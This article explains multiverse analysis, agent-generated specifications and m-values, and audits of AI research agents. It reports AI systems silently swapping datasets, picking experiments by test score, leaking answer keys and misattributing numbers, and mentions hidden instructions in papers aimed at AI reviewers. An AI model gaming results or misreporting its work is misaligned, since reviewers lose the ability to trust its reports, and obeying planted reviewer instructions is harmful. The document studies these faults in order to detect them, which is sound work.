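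The columns on the right show that not adjusting for coffee raises the estimate by about 8 minutes on average, whereas excluding shift workers raises it by about 2 and counting only daily users by about 3. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the analysis should adjust for coffee. It probably should if supplement users drink less coffee, and the four estimates that adjust for it are all close to zero.

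Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Four published critiques had objected to the original analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues identified 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates ranging from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Of these, 1,704 pointed in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

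Every specification used the same storms, so chance alone could push nearly all the estimates in one direction, even by a majority of 1,704 to 24. To allow for this, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, which removed any real connection, and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffle. The test of how many estimates pointed in the same direction gave p = 0.16. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffles, which gives p = 0.85. The storm data therefore look much as they would if names had no effect.

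The same method can also support a finding. In an experiment with fictitious job applications, all 90 specifications showed fewer calls from employers for applicants with distinctively Black names, and the difference was statistically significant in 85. Shuffled data almost never gave such a result (p < 0.002).

Two researchers can still draw up different lists of analyses. Rohrer and colleagues describe two specification curves built from the same surveys of teenagers' technology use and well-being. One team concluded that the association was small. The other disputed some of the first team's choices, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association.

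### Letting agents supply the analyses

Simonsohn and colleagues concede that nobody can think of every valid specification in one sitting. Miao and colleagues hand this job to AI agents in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model reads the question and a description of the data and writes short researcher personas, two with opposing beliefs and one neutral.
2. Several agents work independently under each persona, with a fixed budget.
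3. The agents log every specification they fit, including those they would never have reported.
4. A separate AI reviewer rejects specifications with a serious methodological error.
5. The researcher sorts the remaining results and finds where the reported result falls among them.

Twenty agents per persona produced roughly 6,000 specifications to test whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, and 4,392 of them passed the review. This cost about $100. The researcher can compare any number of published results with the same set.

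The last step produces the m-value, short for multiverse value. If t is the reported result, then

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share of analyses with a result ≥ t)

We double the proportion because an equally unusual result in the other direction would also have counted as extreme. In the table of eight specifications, the estimate of 13 minutes is the highest, so m = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. This is the lowest possible m-value for eight specifications, so the method needs many more.

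One of the human analyses of the immigration data had a Z statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −12.2. Its m-value was 0.03, which means that about 66 of the 4,392 agent specifications had a Z of −12.2 or lower:

m = 2 × 66 / 4,392 ≈ 0.03

The p-value of this analysis is far below one in a billion. This doesn't conflict with the m-value, which measures how often other analyses of the same data would give a result this extreme. The p-value measures how often new data would give a result this extreme under the same analysis if there were no effect. The m-value doesn't measure what would happen if there were no effect.

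If someone picked a specification at random from the reference set, m would be below 0.05 about 5% of the time, whether or not immigration has any effect. The m-value also has a margin of error. If the 4,392 specifications were independent, the estimate of 0.03 would be accurate to within about 0.007. But each run contributed up to 100 related specifications, so the 66 extreme ones could in principle all come from a single run. Miao and colleagues therefore resample whole runs when they calculate the uncertainty.

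### What the immigration analyses showed

Of the 4,392 estimates, 71% were negative, meaning that more immigration was associated with less support for welfare. The middle 95% of the Z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. An analyst could therefore have used the same data to report either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

The most important choice was whether to measure the flow of new immigrants or the number already living in a country. The odds of a positive estimate were about five times as high with a measure of flow, and about a ninth as high with a measure of the number already there. A program given only descriptions of two specifications, one with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, would have identified the positive one 92% of the time. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the program could have learned from near-copies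 of these specifications by the same agent.

The middle 95% of the estimates spanned 0.040 on the scale of the effect itself, about 2.8 times the width of a typical 95% confidence interval (0.014). Miao and colleagues conclude that the choice of analysis adds much more uncertainty here than sampling does. The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because estimates from small groups of countries also vary by chance and because Miao and colleagues left out the widest 2.5% of the confidence intervals.

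Part of the spread also arises because the analyses address different questions. A sudden rise in immigration may affect support for public housing differently from how a large, settled immigrant population affects support for pensions. Rohrer and colleagues say that when analyses estimate different quantities, it is unclear what the variation in results means. They cite a reanalysis by Auspurg (2025) of another large multiverse, in which much of the variation came from models that were no longer justified once the question was made precise.

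### Did the human teams report selectively?

Miao and colleagues then compared 897 results from 42 human teams with the agents' distribution. If the teams' results had followed that distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01, but 13.5% and 1.8% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

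The human results clearly differ from the agents', but selection is only one possible reason. The agents' specifications had passed a review that covered how they calculated uncertainty, whereas Miao and colleagues describe no similar review of the human ones. Everyone in a country shares the same immigration figure, so an analysis that treats some 150,000 survey respondents as independent will have a standard error that is far too small and a Z that is far too large. A team that made this mistake would get an extreme Z even if it had fitted only one model.

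The analysis with Z = −12.2 may be a case of this kind. Its estimate was −0.35. In the unit used for the other estimates, that would mean that support for welfare drops by 35 percentage points when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point, which is hard to believe. Miao and colleagues don't give the unit, so the estimate may be on a different scale.

The teams also reported about 21 results each on average. A team that publishes 21 specifications is not hiding its search the way an agent does when it runs 100 and reports only one. Because results from the same team tend to be similar, a few unusual teams could account for much of the excess.

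Evidence on whether the teams' beliefs influenced their results is mixed. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, the original report on the project, found no significant association between researchers' results and their characteristics, including their prior preferences. A later analysis by Borjas and Breznau (2026) found the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams that Miao and colleagues compared with their agents.

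Another explanation is that people use methods that agents don't. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that none of the agents' specifications used. Miao and colleagues compared only the type of model, so the overlap could be smaller than 80% if specifications also had to match on countries, years and adjustments.

Miao and colleagues checked whether the reference set depends on the model that builds it by rebuilding it with Codex and GPT-5.4, and 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This is good agreement, although two sets that each flagged 13.5% of results at random would agree on about 77%. The check does not show how much the instructions matter. Miao and colleagues told the agents which seven kinds of choices to vary, and a different list might have produced a different spread.

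### When the unusual analysis is the right one

An analysis can be unusual because it is better than the others. Suppose agents propose 1,001 specifications for the sleep survey. Of these, 1,000 ignore coffee and give estimates between 5 and 15 minutes, while one adjusts for coffee and gives an estimate of 1 minute. The m-value of the 1-minute estimate is 2 × 1/1,001, or about 0.002. If coffee distorts the comparison, the only sound analysis looks the most suspicious, and adding another thousand specifications that ignore coffee would make it look even more suspicious.

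A reviewer would not necessarily remove the thousand. Miao and colleagues told human and AI reviewers not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the same survey would share. This is sensible for judging one paper, since no analysis of a survey can rule out every confounder. But a bias common to all the specifications then stays in the reference set and shifts its centre. Reviewers also disagreed a good deal about which analyses were faulty, so another panel might have admitted a different set.

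In the immigration data, for example, specifications that pooled all countries tended to give positive estimates, while those that compared each country with itself over time tended to give negative ones. Countries differ in many ways besides immigration, so some researchers would trust only the within-country comparisons. The m-value weights every specification equally, so an agent that fits five slight variations of a weak model gives that model five times the weight of a strong one fitted once.

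Rohrer and colleagues discuss a related mistake, the "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the result that appears most often in a multiverse is the most likely to be true. How often a result appears depends partly on how many variations the analysts thought of. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) also warns that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and says there is no "correct" multiverse.

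The centre of the reference set also determines which results look extreme. Because the agents' estimates leaned negative, a human result with Z = 3 has an m-value below 0.05, but one with Z = −5 does not, although its p-value is much smaller. An analyst who wants a positive effect could also search through analyses until she gets Z = 2.5 (p of about 0.01) and still have an m-value above 0.05. Miao and colleagues call a small p-value with a large m-value a "robust signal", but this combination may only mean that many analyses share the same bias.

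A small m-value shows that a result is unusual among the analyses in a particular set. That is a good reason to look for the choice that made it unusual and ask whether the researcher had grounds for it. The researcher may have had good grounds, such as a design registered in advance or the need to remove a known bias. The m-value alone cannot show that the claim is false or that anyone selected the analysis for its result.

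### Keeping the agent and changing the data

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) makes two of these objections: that the m-value depends on its reference distribution, and that a small m-value is not evidence for or against an effect. It proposes keeping the agent and its instructions fixed and varying the data instead, to learn how the agent's choice of analysis distorts the p-values it reports when there is no effect.

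In a simple version for the supplement study, the researcher would shuffle the labels "user" and "non-user" among the 1,200 people, give the shuffled data to the same agent with the same instructions, and repeat this a few hundred times. Suppose the agent reported p = 0.03 on the real data. If it also reports a p-value of 0.03 or less in 40% of the shuffled datasets, its original result is weak evidence, however good the analysis looks. This test doesn't require anyone to decide which specifications are reasonable. At the price of Miao and colleagues' runs, 200 repeats would cost about $340.

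This works only if the researcher still has the agent and its exact instructions, so she couldn't use it on a published human analysis. Shuffling also wouldn't detect the problem with coffee, because it breaks the link between supplements and coffee as well as the one between supplements and sleep. The shuffled datasets therefore no longer contain the bias that may have produced the original result.

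## Checking reports against code, data and logs

Someone has to compare an agent's report with its code, data and logs to check whether the report accurately describes what the agent did. Reruns on shuffled data only test how easily the agent finds patterns that aren't there.

A reader who has only the report can check whether its numbers are consistent with each other. If 20 people each rate their sleep with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. A test called GRIM looks for such averages, and a program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, statcheck found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers it examined. These checks can't detect that an agent never ran the analysis it reports if the numbers it made up are consistent.

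The code shows which people a program excludes and which data it trains on, but not whether the agent ran it. The result files contain what the runs produced. Only the execution log also covers abandoned attempts and the files the agent opened. For each fault, the table lists the first of these three records where a reviewer could find it.

| Fault | First record that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| A conclusion stronger than the reported numbers | Report |
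| A score or study design that does not fit the question | Report, if it describes them fully |
| A method that differs from the one described | Code |
| Training on test data, or results typed into the program | Code |
| A number taken from the wrong run or measure | Result files |
| Planned runs that never happened | Result files, or the log if runs leave no files |
| Test data opened during development | Log |
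| Many specifications tried and one reported | Log of every run |

Many common faults cannot be seen in the report. In *Into the Unknown*, for example, 90 of the 135 papers did not match their code. Reviewers can also miss faults that are visible.

### Two research systems and an invented task

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, go wrong and whether an auditor can tell. Both systems can take a research task and produce a complete paper without human help. Undark's account of made-up datasets is based on this experiment.

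Luo and colleagues invented a new task, because the underlying models might have memorised the data from a familiar task or learned which datasets are popular. The systems had to build a program that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, for example that a sequence must contain exactly three triangles and have a red shape in fourth place.

The first test checked whether the systems favour easy datasets. They had to choose 4 datasets from 20, which had random names and appeared in random order. In one version of the task, they could also see the best accuracy supposedly reached on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones.

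Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list. AI Scientist-v2 chose about evenly across five levels of difficulty when it saw no existing accuracies. When it did see them, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, up from 18%. Choosing easier datasets makes high scores more likely, but it is not clearly an attempt to look good, since a high existing accuracy is also harder to beat. Only about a third of its research plans named a dataset.

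The second test was for data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during development. Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on those cases and score only 80% or 70%, respectively. A higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

Each system did 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% limit once, reporting 71%. AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% three times and 97% once. The code showed that the systems had replaced the data they were given with a smaller sample or with data they had generated themselves, often without mentioning it in their papers. Neither system had looked at the test labels. In one log, Agent Laboratory gave faster training as its reason for replacing the data. Luo and colleagues could spot the inflated scores because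 they had set the limit themselves, but an ordinary reader would have had no reason to doubt the scores.

For the third test, they invented two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many colours. They could lower the score on either measure by reversing labels on one kind of sequence, then check whether a system reported only the better score.

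Which measures were reported depended more on their order in the instructions than on the results. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs, whether or not it gave the better result. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. AI Scientist-v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, often substituting a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately chose the better figure.

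### Choosing by the test score

The clearest fault was in how the systems select the experiment to develop or report. Both use a language model with access to the test scores to judge the candidates. Luo and colleagues gave this judge sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then swapped the test scores, so that the best candidate in training and validation had the worst test score and the worst candidate had the best. A judge that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices in both versions.

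| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the swap, AI Scientist-v2 chose the worst candidate about half the time. This selective analysis is built into the harness, and readers can't detect it from a paper that presents only the chosen candidate. Because the swapped scores were artificial, the experiment doesn't measure how much the systems inflate their results in normal use.

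Both systems are now old. Luo and colleagues ran AI Scientist-v2 using OpenAI's o3-mini to write the code, and newer models may well follow instructions about datasets and measures more closely. But a better model would not necessarily fix the selection step if the harness still shows it the test scores.

### Auditing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They gave the model rules for recognising the fault and either the paper alone or the paper with its code and logs.

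| Fault | Faulty projects caught, paper alone | Faulty projects caught, with code and logs | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused measure | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, no better than chance, and when checking for data leakage it flagged sound projects (56%) more often than faulty ones. With the code and logs, it was right 74% of the time. Luo and colleagues give a p-value below 10⁻⁷ for all four improvements. For the choice of datasets, however, correct verdicts rose from 115 to 145 out of 200, and an ordinary comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.002, which is still good evidence of an improvement.

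Even the better auditor raises many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted papers have one of these faults. At the average rates in the experiment, the auditor would flag 78 of the faulty papers and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Only about 22% of the flagged papers would be faulty. The experiment added code and logs together, so it can't show how much each contributed. When the systems seldom produced a fault, such as data leakage, Luo and colleagues inserted it into the code and changed the logs to match.

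Queen and colleagues found a much larger difference with newer models and their own system, DiscoveryAgent. They took 50 claims from its report on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. An auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 is high only if the auditor finds most of the false claims and raises few false alarms. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.67.

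Logs also have to be easy to follow. When Queen and colleagues repeated the test with two other systems, their auditors missed more errors because the evidence was scattered. Only three of six auditors found that a figure of 58.7% should have been 44.3%, which required following a pointer from a summary to another file. Three auditors all missed the removal of a warning that the same data had been used both to choose and to evaluate a model.

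Queen and colleagues also gave human reviewers an hour to find errors planted in a paper. Four reviewers had the paper and code, and four others also had the logs and an AI agent that could search them. In the first group, 1 of 21 reported problems matched a planted error, compared with 14 of 33 in the second. The other reported problems may also have been real. With four people per group, the size of the difference is uncertain, and it is unclear whether the logs or the AI agent mattered more. Some planted errors may have contradicted only the logs, in which case the first group could not have found them.

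### Real numbers in the wrong place

A report can describe an experiment that took place and still give a number from another one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found several patterns when they traced numbers in papers from *Into the Unknown*:

- An agent reported an error of 0.045 for its method. The matching value in its files was a standard deviation from a different experiment.
- A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method belonged to the baseline it was supposed to beat.
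- An average over three runs was the result of a single run.
- A "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line saying that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample included 211 numbers that were results rather than settings. Of these, 158 had a proper source and 53 did not. For 47 of the 53, the value appeared in the agent's files as something else, and for the other 6 it didn't appear at all. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way.

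That estimate is less reliable than it looks, because the files contain so many numbers that most values will match one by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported values, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. An invented number would therefore usually have been counted as misattributed rather than invented. The match with the timing line is probably a coincidence too, although they say that only a few matches came from unrelated lines.

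The benchmark's grading also supports their explanation. Its judge gave failing marks on 52% of the questions about whether a paper matched its code, but on only 1% of those about results typed into the program. Typically, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the log recorded 320, or ten repetitions where the agent had run nine. These errors look more like careless reporting than invented experiments, though they don't show where any particular number came from.

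### Tracing a number to its source

Because nearly every value appears somewhere, searching the files for it is a poor check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the result files. One paper, for example, gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and a result file contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The program scores such a match as

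score = shared words / √(words in the paper's context × words in either context)

If the paper's context has 9 distinct words and the file's label has 5, with 4 in common, the two contain 10 distinct words in total. The score is then 4/√(9 × 10), or about 0.42, which is above the program's minimum of 0.12.

The program then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. If any of them scores as high as the real one, the match could be a coincidence, so the program does not certify it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the program with a simple search and with Claude Opus 5.5, which they gave the passage and the three best matches.

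| Check | Properly sourced numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| Program comparing words and nearby values | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 150 | 19 |

The program is correct for 92% of the numbers it certifies, but it certifies only about a quarter of all results. Most of the rest also have a proper source, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a mistake. The program often fails when one sentence contains several numbers, because the surrounding words then don't match any single result well. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest running the program first, then using a language model to decide which of the remaining numbers a person should check.

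Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the program on 99 of the 135 papers. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14%, although the benchmark's judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the judge had only two or three questions per paper about the sources of numbers, so it checked mainly the headline results. They treat this as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers to test it.

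They recommend that agents insert numbers from result files automatically instead of retyping them. This should prevent copying errors, but an agent could still insert the wrong entry. A correctly inserted number can also come from a flawed analysis. In the COPD trial with the reversed groups, a reader could have traced every number to the analyst's output, and the conclusion would still have been backwards. A reader could also trace the sleep supplement result from the report to the code without finding an error, even though it came from the best of forty specifications.

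### When 936 agents checked one another

A much larger experiment tested what agents find when they review each other's work. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), agents from 35 laboratories shared the research platform alphaXiv from 19 August to 12 November 2026. People chose the broad topics and set the budgets, while the 936 agents chose hypotheses, ran experiments and published 936 studies with code and data. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and others describe the experiment in *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

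The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, or about 2,000 per study. Other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved outputs and reproduced every claim they tested. This is evidence against copying errors, but the check can't detect faults in the program that produced the outputs.

One laboratory founded a journal with AI editors and referees, and its referees normally read only the text. During an interruption in their work, the editor read the code of three submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each:

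- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- The instructions to a model contained the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

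The text-only referees had trouble telling faulty papers from corrected ones. They identified the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation.

Their criticisms were still useful as suggestions for what to test. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms (49%) and in 24 of 120 tests of minor ones (20%). Several criticisms may concern the same paper, so these percentages are not the share of papers that were wrong. The referees had raised many important problems, but nobody could tell which objections were right without running the code.

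### Corrections and remaining errors

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents also corrected themselves, publicly withdrawing or changing claims a total of 32 times before publication. Times Higher Education quotes one correction that began "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". Nobody knows how many mistakes these agents failed to correct, so the count is weak evidence of the finished papers' accuracy.

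Interpretation of results remained weak. Maier reports that 68% of 552 abstracts with null results treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as if they showed a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. A careful reader can spot the first mistake in the abstract, but has to check the raw output to find the second.

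The study also compared 202 agent papers with similar human preprints. Two Gemini models, which saw only the text, rated the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence. These ratings deserve little weight because the study found text-only review unreliable, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups it examined failed a basic check using text with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results.

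Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the study has not been peer-reviewed and that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened. All the research was computational, and most of it used fairly small language models, so other agents could rerun the experiments. Rerunning a study that needs a supercomputer or confidential patient records would be much harder.

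### What checking costs, and who has to provide the records

Reading the text is cheap. The agents' journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program needs no language model, but it could not finish 15 of the 135 submissions within its time limit of 20 to 40 minutes, and 16 were too large for the 10 GB of storage available. Rerunning the experiments costs even more, and a person has to judge the warnings that remain.

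Reviewers need the records to make any of these checks. Luo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that journals and conferences mainly assessed the finished paper and only sometimes the code. By then, papers written with AI research systems had passed review at workshops of one major machine-learning conference and at the main meeting of a leading language-technology conference. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues organised a conference at which AI agents were both the primary authors and reviewers, which they describe in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025).

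Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and audit the complete logs and generated code from any research an AI system has conducted autonomously. To stop researchers from submitting only their most convenient run, the requirement would have to cover every run on the question and rely on a record they cannot edit, such as one kept by the model's provider. Luo and colleagues also warn that authors have hidden instructions in papers to influence AI reviewers. Someone could also hide instructions in a log, where a human reader is even less likely to notice them.

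## Research tools that build in rules and review

A reviewer who compares an agent's report with its logs finds mistakes only after the analysis is over. Brain Researcher, the harness for brain-imaging research that Chen and colleagues presented in August 2026, applies many of the same checks during the analysis. Scientists use it with an ordinary coding agent, such as Claude Code, which writes scripts and explains results. The agent has to request datasets, tools and verdicts from Brain Researcher, and it can't overrule the answers. For example, it can't mark a run as successful if the expected files don't exist.

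### One run, from question to claim card

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether functional connectivity predicts people's scores on a behavioural test. The agent first turns her question into a structured request that specifies the kind of analysis, the scans, the score and the expected output. Brain Researcher then searches a registry of about 2,100 tool descriptions and a knowledge graph (a database that links publications, brain regions, mental tasks, datasets and tools). It returns the datasets and methods that fit, and the researcher decides which analyses are admissible.

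Next, Brain Researcher compiles the rules for those analyses. Breaking a hard rule makes an analysis invalid. In this example, the data must include a list that assigns each person to a cross-validation fold. The agent also must not rescale the data before dividing them into folds, because that would leak information from the test folds. A soft rule covers a choice that experts dispute, such as whether to remove the brain's average signal from the scans. The researcher may remove it, but she has to run the analysis both ways or add a caveat.

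In Brain Researcher, the researcher approves a commitment card before any analysis runs. The card sets out the question, the admissible alternatives and the results that would count as success or failure. Brain Researcher then seals the card with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Changing one word would change the hash, so anyone who recalculates it later can detect the edit. This works only if the original hash is stored where the researcher can't replace it. Like a registration date, the seal can't show that nobody analysed the data before writing the card.

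Before each tool call, a rule checker compares the proposed inputs and settings with the tool's requirements. If the list of folds is missing, the run stops here. Otherwise the agent carries out the analysis, and Brain Researcher collects the plan, tool calls, files, logs and failed attempts in a permanent record. A review layer then looks for problems such as leakage, uncorrected multiple tests and causal language that the evidence can't support. Its verdict goes on a claim card. The supplement to the paper includes one from an earlier prediction study:

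| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A fixed model predicts a five-part behavioural measure from connectivity (r = 0.190) |
| Status | Accepted |
| Scope | One cohort, one way of processing the scans, no external test |
| Checks passed | Comparison with shuffled data; correction for having searched 38 pipelines |
| Check failed | After adjustment for demographics and IQ, r fell to 0.105, which is 55% of the original value; the rule required 70% |
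| Still needed | A test on another dataset |

The card puts the failed check next to the claim, where it is hard to miss. "Accepted" seems a generous status for a correlation that shrinks by almost half after adjustment, and the card has a field warning that the status doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

The record is complete only if the agent works only through Brain Researcher's tools, because the system doesn't automatically capture what the agent runs elsewhere. If the agent hasn't supplied the information a review rule needs, the system may skip the rule or only issue a warning. Chen and colleagues list many more rules than the software enforces, and the rest serve as guidance for reviewers.

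### Six verdicts

In the studies that Chen and colleagues report, every claim ends in one of six states. The examples below apply their definitions to the invented sleep supplement study.

| State | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The result holds in most admissible specifications, no single defensible choice reverses it, and it passes every check that the wording requires | Users sleep longer in nearly all specifications, and the report claims only an association in this survey |
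| Qualified | The result holds only under named conditions | Users sleep longer according to the questionnaire but not according to the wrist tracker |
| Revised | The claim fails a check, the researcher changes the target, measure or test, and the new version passes the same rules | The tracker counted unworn nights as zero hours, and a corrected analysis passes |
| Blocked | A problem with the data, design or sample size rules out a firm conclusion, whatever the estimate | Only eight people took the supplement for a full year |
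| Rejected | The claim fails its test against chance, its replication or its required level of support | Shuffled labels often give an equally strong association |
| Deferred | The claim passes the internal checks but not yet the next required stage | The plan requires a second survey, which isn't finished |

The system can also refer a decision to a human expert, but the referral isn't a final verdict. Only accepted and qualified claims enter the system's memory, where later analyses can retrieve them.

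A claim labelled "qualified" may have very little support. In the schizophrenia study described below, one hypothesis held in only 18.8% of specifications but still counted as qualified, because the support came from identifiable groups of them. In a search of several hundred specifications, some group will often support a hypothesis by chance, so hypotheses are rarely rejected under this rule. Readers need the conditions and the percentage as well as the label.

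### Choosing tools and citing sources

Chen and colleagues gave seven models 60 requests for neuroimaging analyses, once with Brain Researcher and once with only general-purpose tools. The agents' first substantive step was correct in 93.6% of cases with Brain Researcher and 23.3% without it. A correct step had to match the kind of analysis and provide every capability the task required. By a more lenient measure, the first step covered an average of 94.5% of the required capabilities with Brain Researcher and 49.8% without it, so agents without it often chose a partly suitable step.

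All seven models improved, and luck can't plausibly explain a gain of 70 percentage points. But the comparison removed the registry, the knowledge graph and the rules together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In a separate test, agents without direct access to the graph still chose an acceptable route in 86.2% of cases. This suggests most of the gain came from other parts, probably the registry. An ordinary searchable list of the same tools might do nearly as well, but Chen and colleagues don't report testing one.

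The tasks may also favour Brain Researcher, because its developers assembled them. To reduce this bias, a co-author who doesn't develop the system helped choose the correct answers, the team fixed those answers before any agent ran, and the judges gave credit for equivalent methods outside Brain Researcher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may still share vocabulary with the registry, which would help agents that can search it. The benchmark also tests little of the rest of an analysis, since an agent can pick the right program and then use it badly.

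In a second benchmark, agents answered 50 questions and cited evidence for their claims. With Brain Researcher, the share of claims with a source that fully supported them rose from 4.6% to 22.0%. Both percentages are low partly because they include claims with no source. With the tool, the agents gave a source for 814 of 1,673 claims, and at least two of three AI judges agreed that the source fully supported the claim in about 45% of those cases. Without it, they gave a source for 469 of 1,525 claims, and roughly 15% of those met the same standard. In most of the remaining failures, the agents cited a real publication about something else.

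The three judges were also among the seven models tested. A human checker agreed with 96% of 272 automated verdicts and answer keys, but apparently could see the verdicts while checking, which tends to raise agreement.

The knowledge graph itself contains many errors. In a random sample of 400 records, Chen and colleagues found 280 correct, 75 wrong and 45 incomplete or impossible to verify. Of the wrong records, 37 gave brain coordinates in one standard system but labelled them as another. An agent that retrieves such a record could look in the wrong part of the brain even though it has a proper source.

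### A result that depends on the measure of connectivity

Three research groups tried Brain Researcher on their own questions. One of them studied connectivity in 182 people with schizophrenia and 181 healthy controls. Its method, NeuroMark, divides brain activity into networks and measures 5,460 connections per person, one for each pair of 105 networks. The group had three hypotheses:

- A few factors that each summarise many connections distinguish patients from controls better than the individual connections do.
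- Patients and controls differ more in connections between domains (groups of networks with related functions) than in connections within a domain.
- The summary factors give most of their weight to connections between domains.

Brain Researcher expanded the analysis into 480 specifications by varying the connectivity measure, the adjustments, the way connections were summarised, the classifier and the division into domains. Several of these choices don't affect the test of the second hypothesis, so the 480 specifications contained only 24 different tests of it. Twelve of the 24 supported the hypothesis, and the connectivity measure determined which ones.

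| Measure of connectivity | What it captures | Tests that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely two networks' activity follows a straight-line relationship | All |
| Spearman correlation | The same idea, using ranks instead of raw values | All |
| Partial correlation | The relationship that remains after removing what the two networks share with others | None |
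| Mutual information | Any statistical dependence, including curved relationships | None |

Half the tests supported the hypothesis, but the answer never varied within a measure. The overall figure alone could suggest a weak, inconsistent effect. Chen and colleagues can't explain why the measures gave different results. The two measures that didn't support the hypothesis differ from ordinary correlation in different ways, and shared activity, scale, statistical power and curved relationships could all contribute.

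The results of the brain-imaging study mentioned earlier looked very different when first scored. After a server fault, the system had handed the work to a general-purpose coding agent, which counted significant differences in either direction as support, and support seemed almost universal. A human reviewer caught the problem, which the automated review had missed, and the team rescored the results with a rule that also required a larger difference between domains than within them.

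The mistaken count also gives a clue about the 12 unfavourable tests. If almost every test was significant in one direction or the other, most of these 12 must have been significant against the hypothesis. Partial correlation and mutual information would then contradict the hypothesis, which is stronger evidence against it than a failure to find support, and the label "qualified" doesn't convey this.

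The other two hypotheses did worse. The summary factors beat the individual connections in only 18.8% of specifications, and the third hypothesis held in 26.0%. All three claims ended as qualified.

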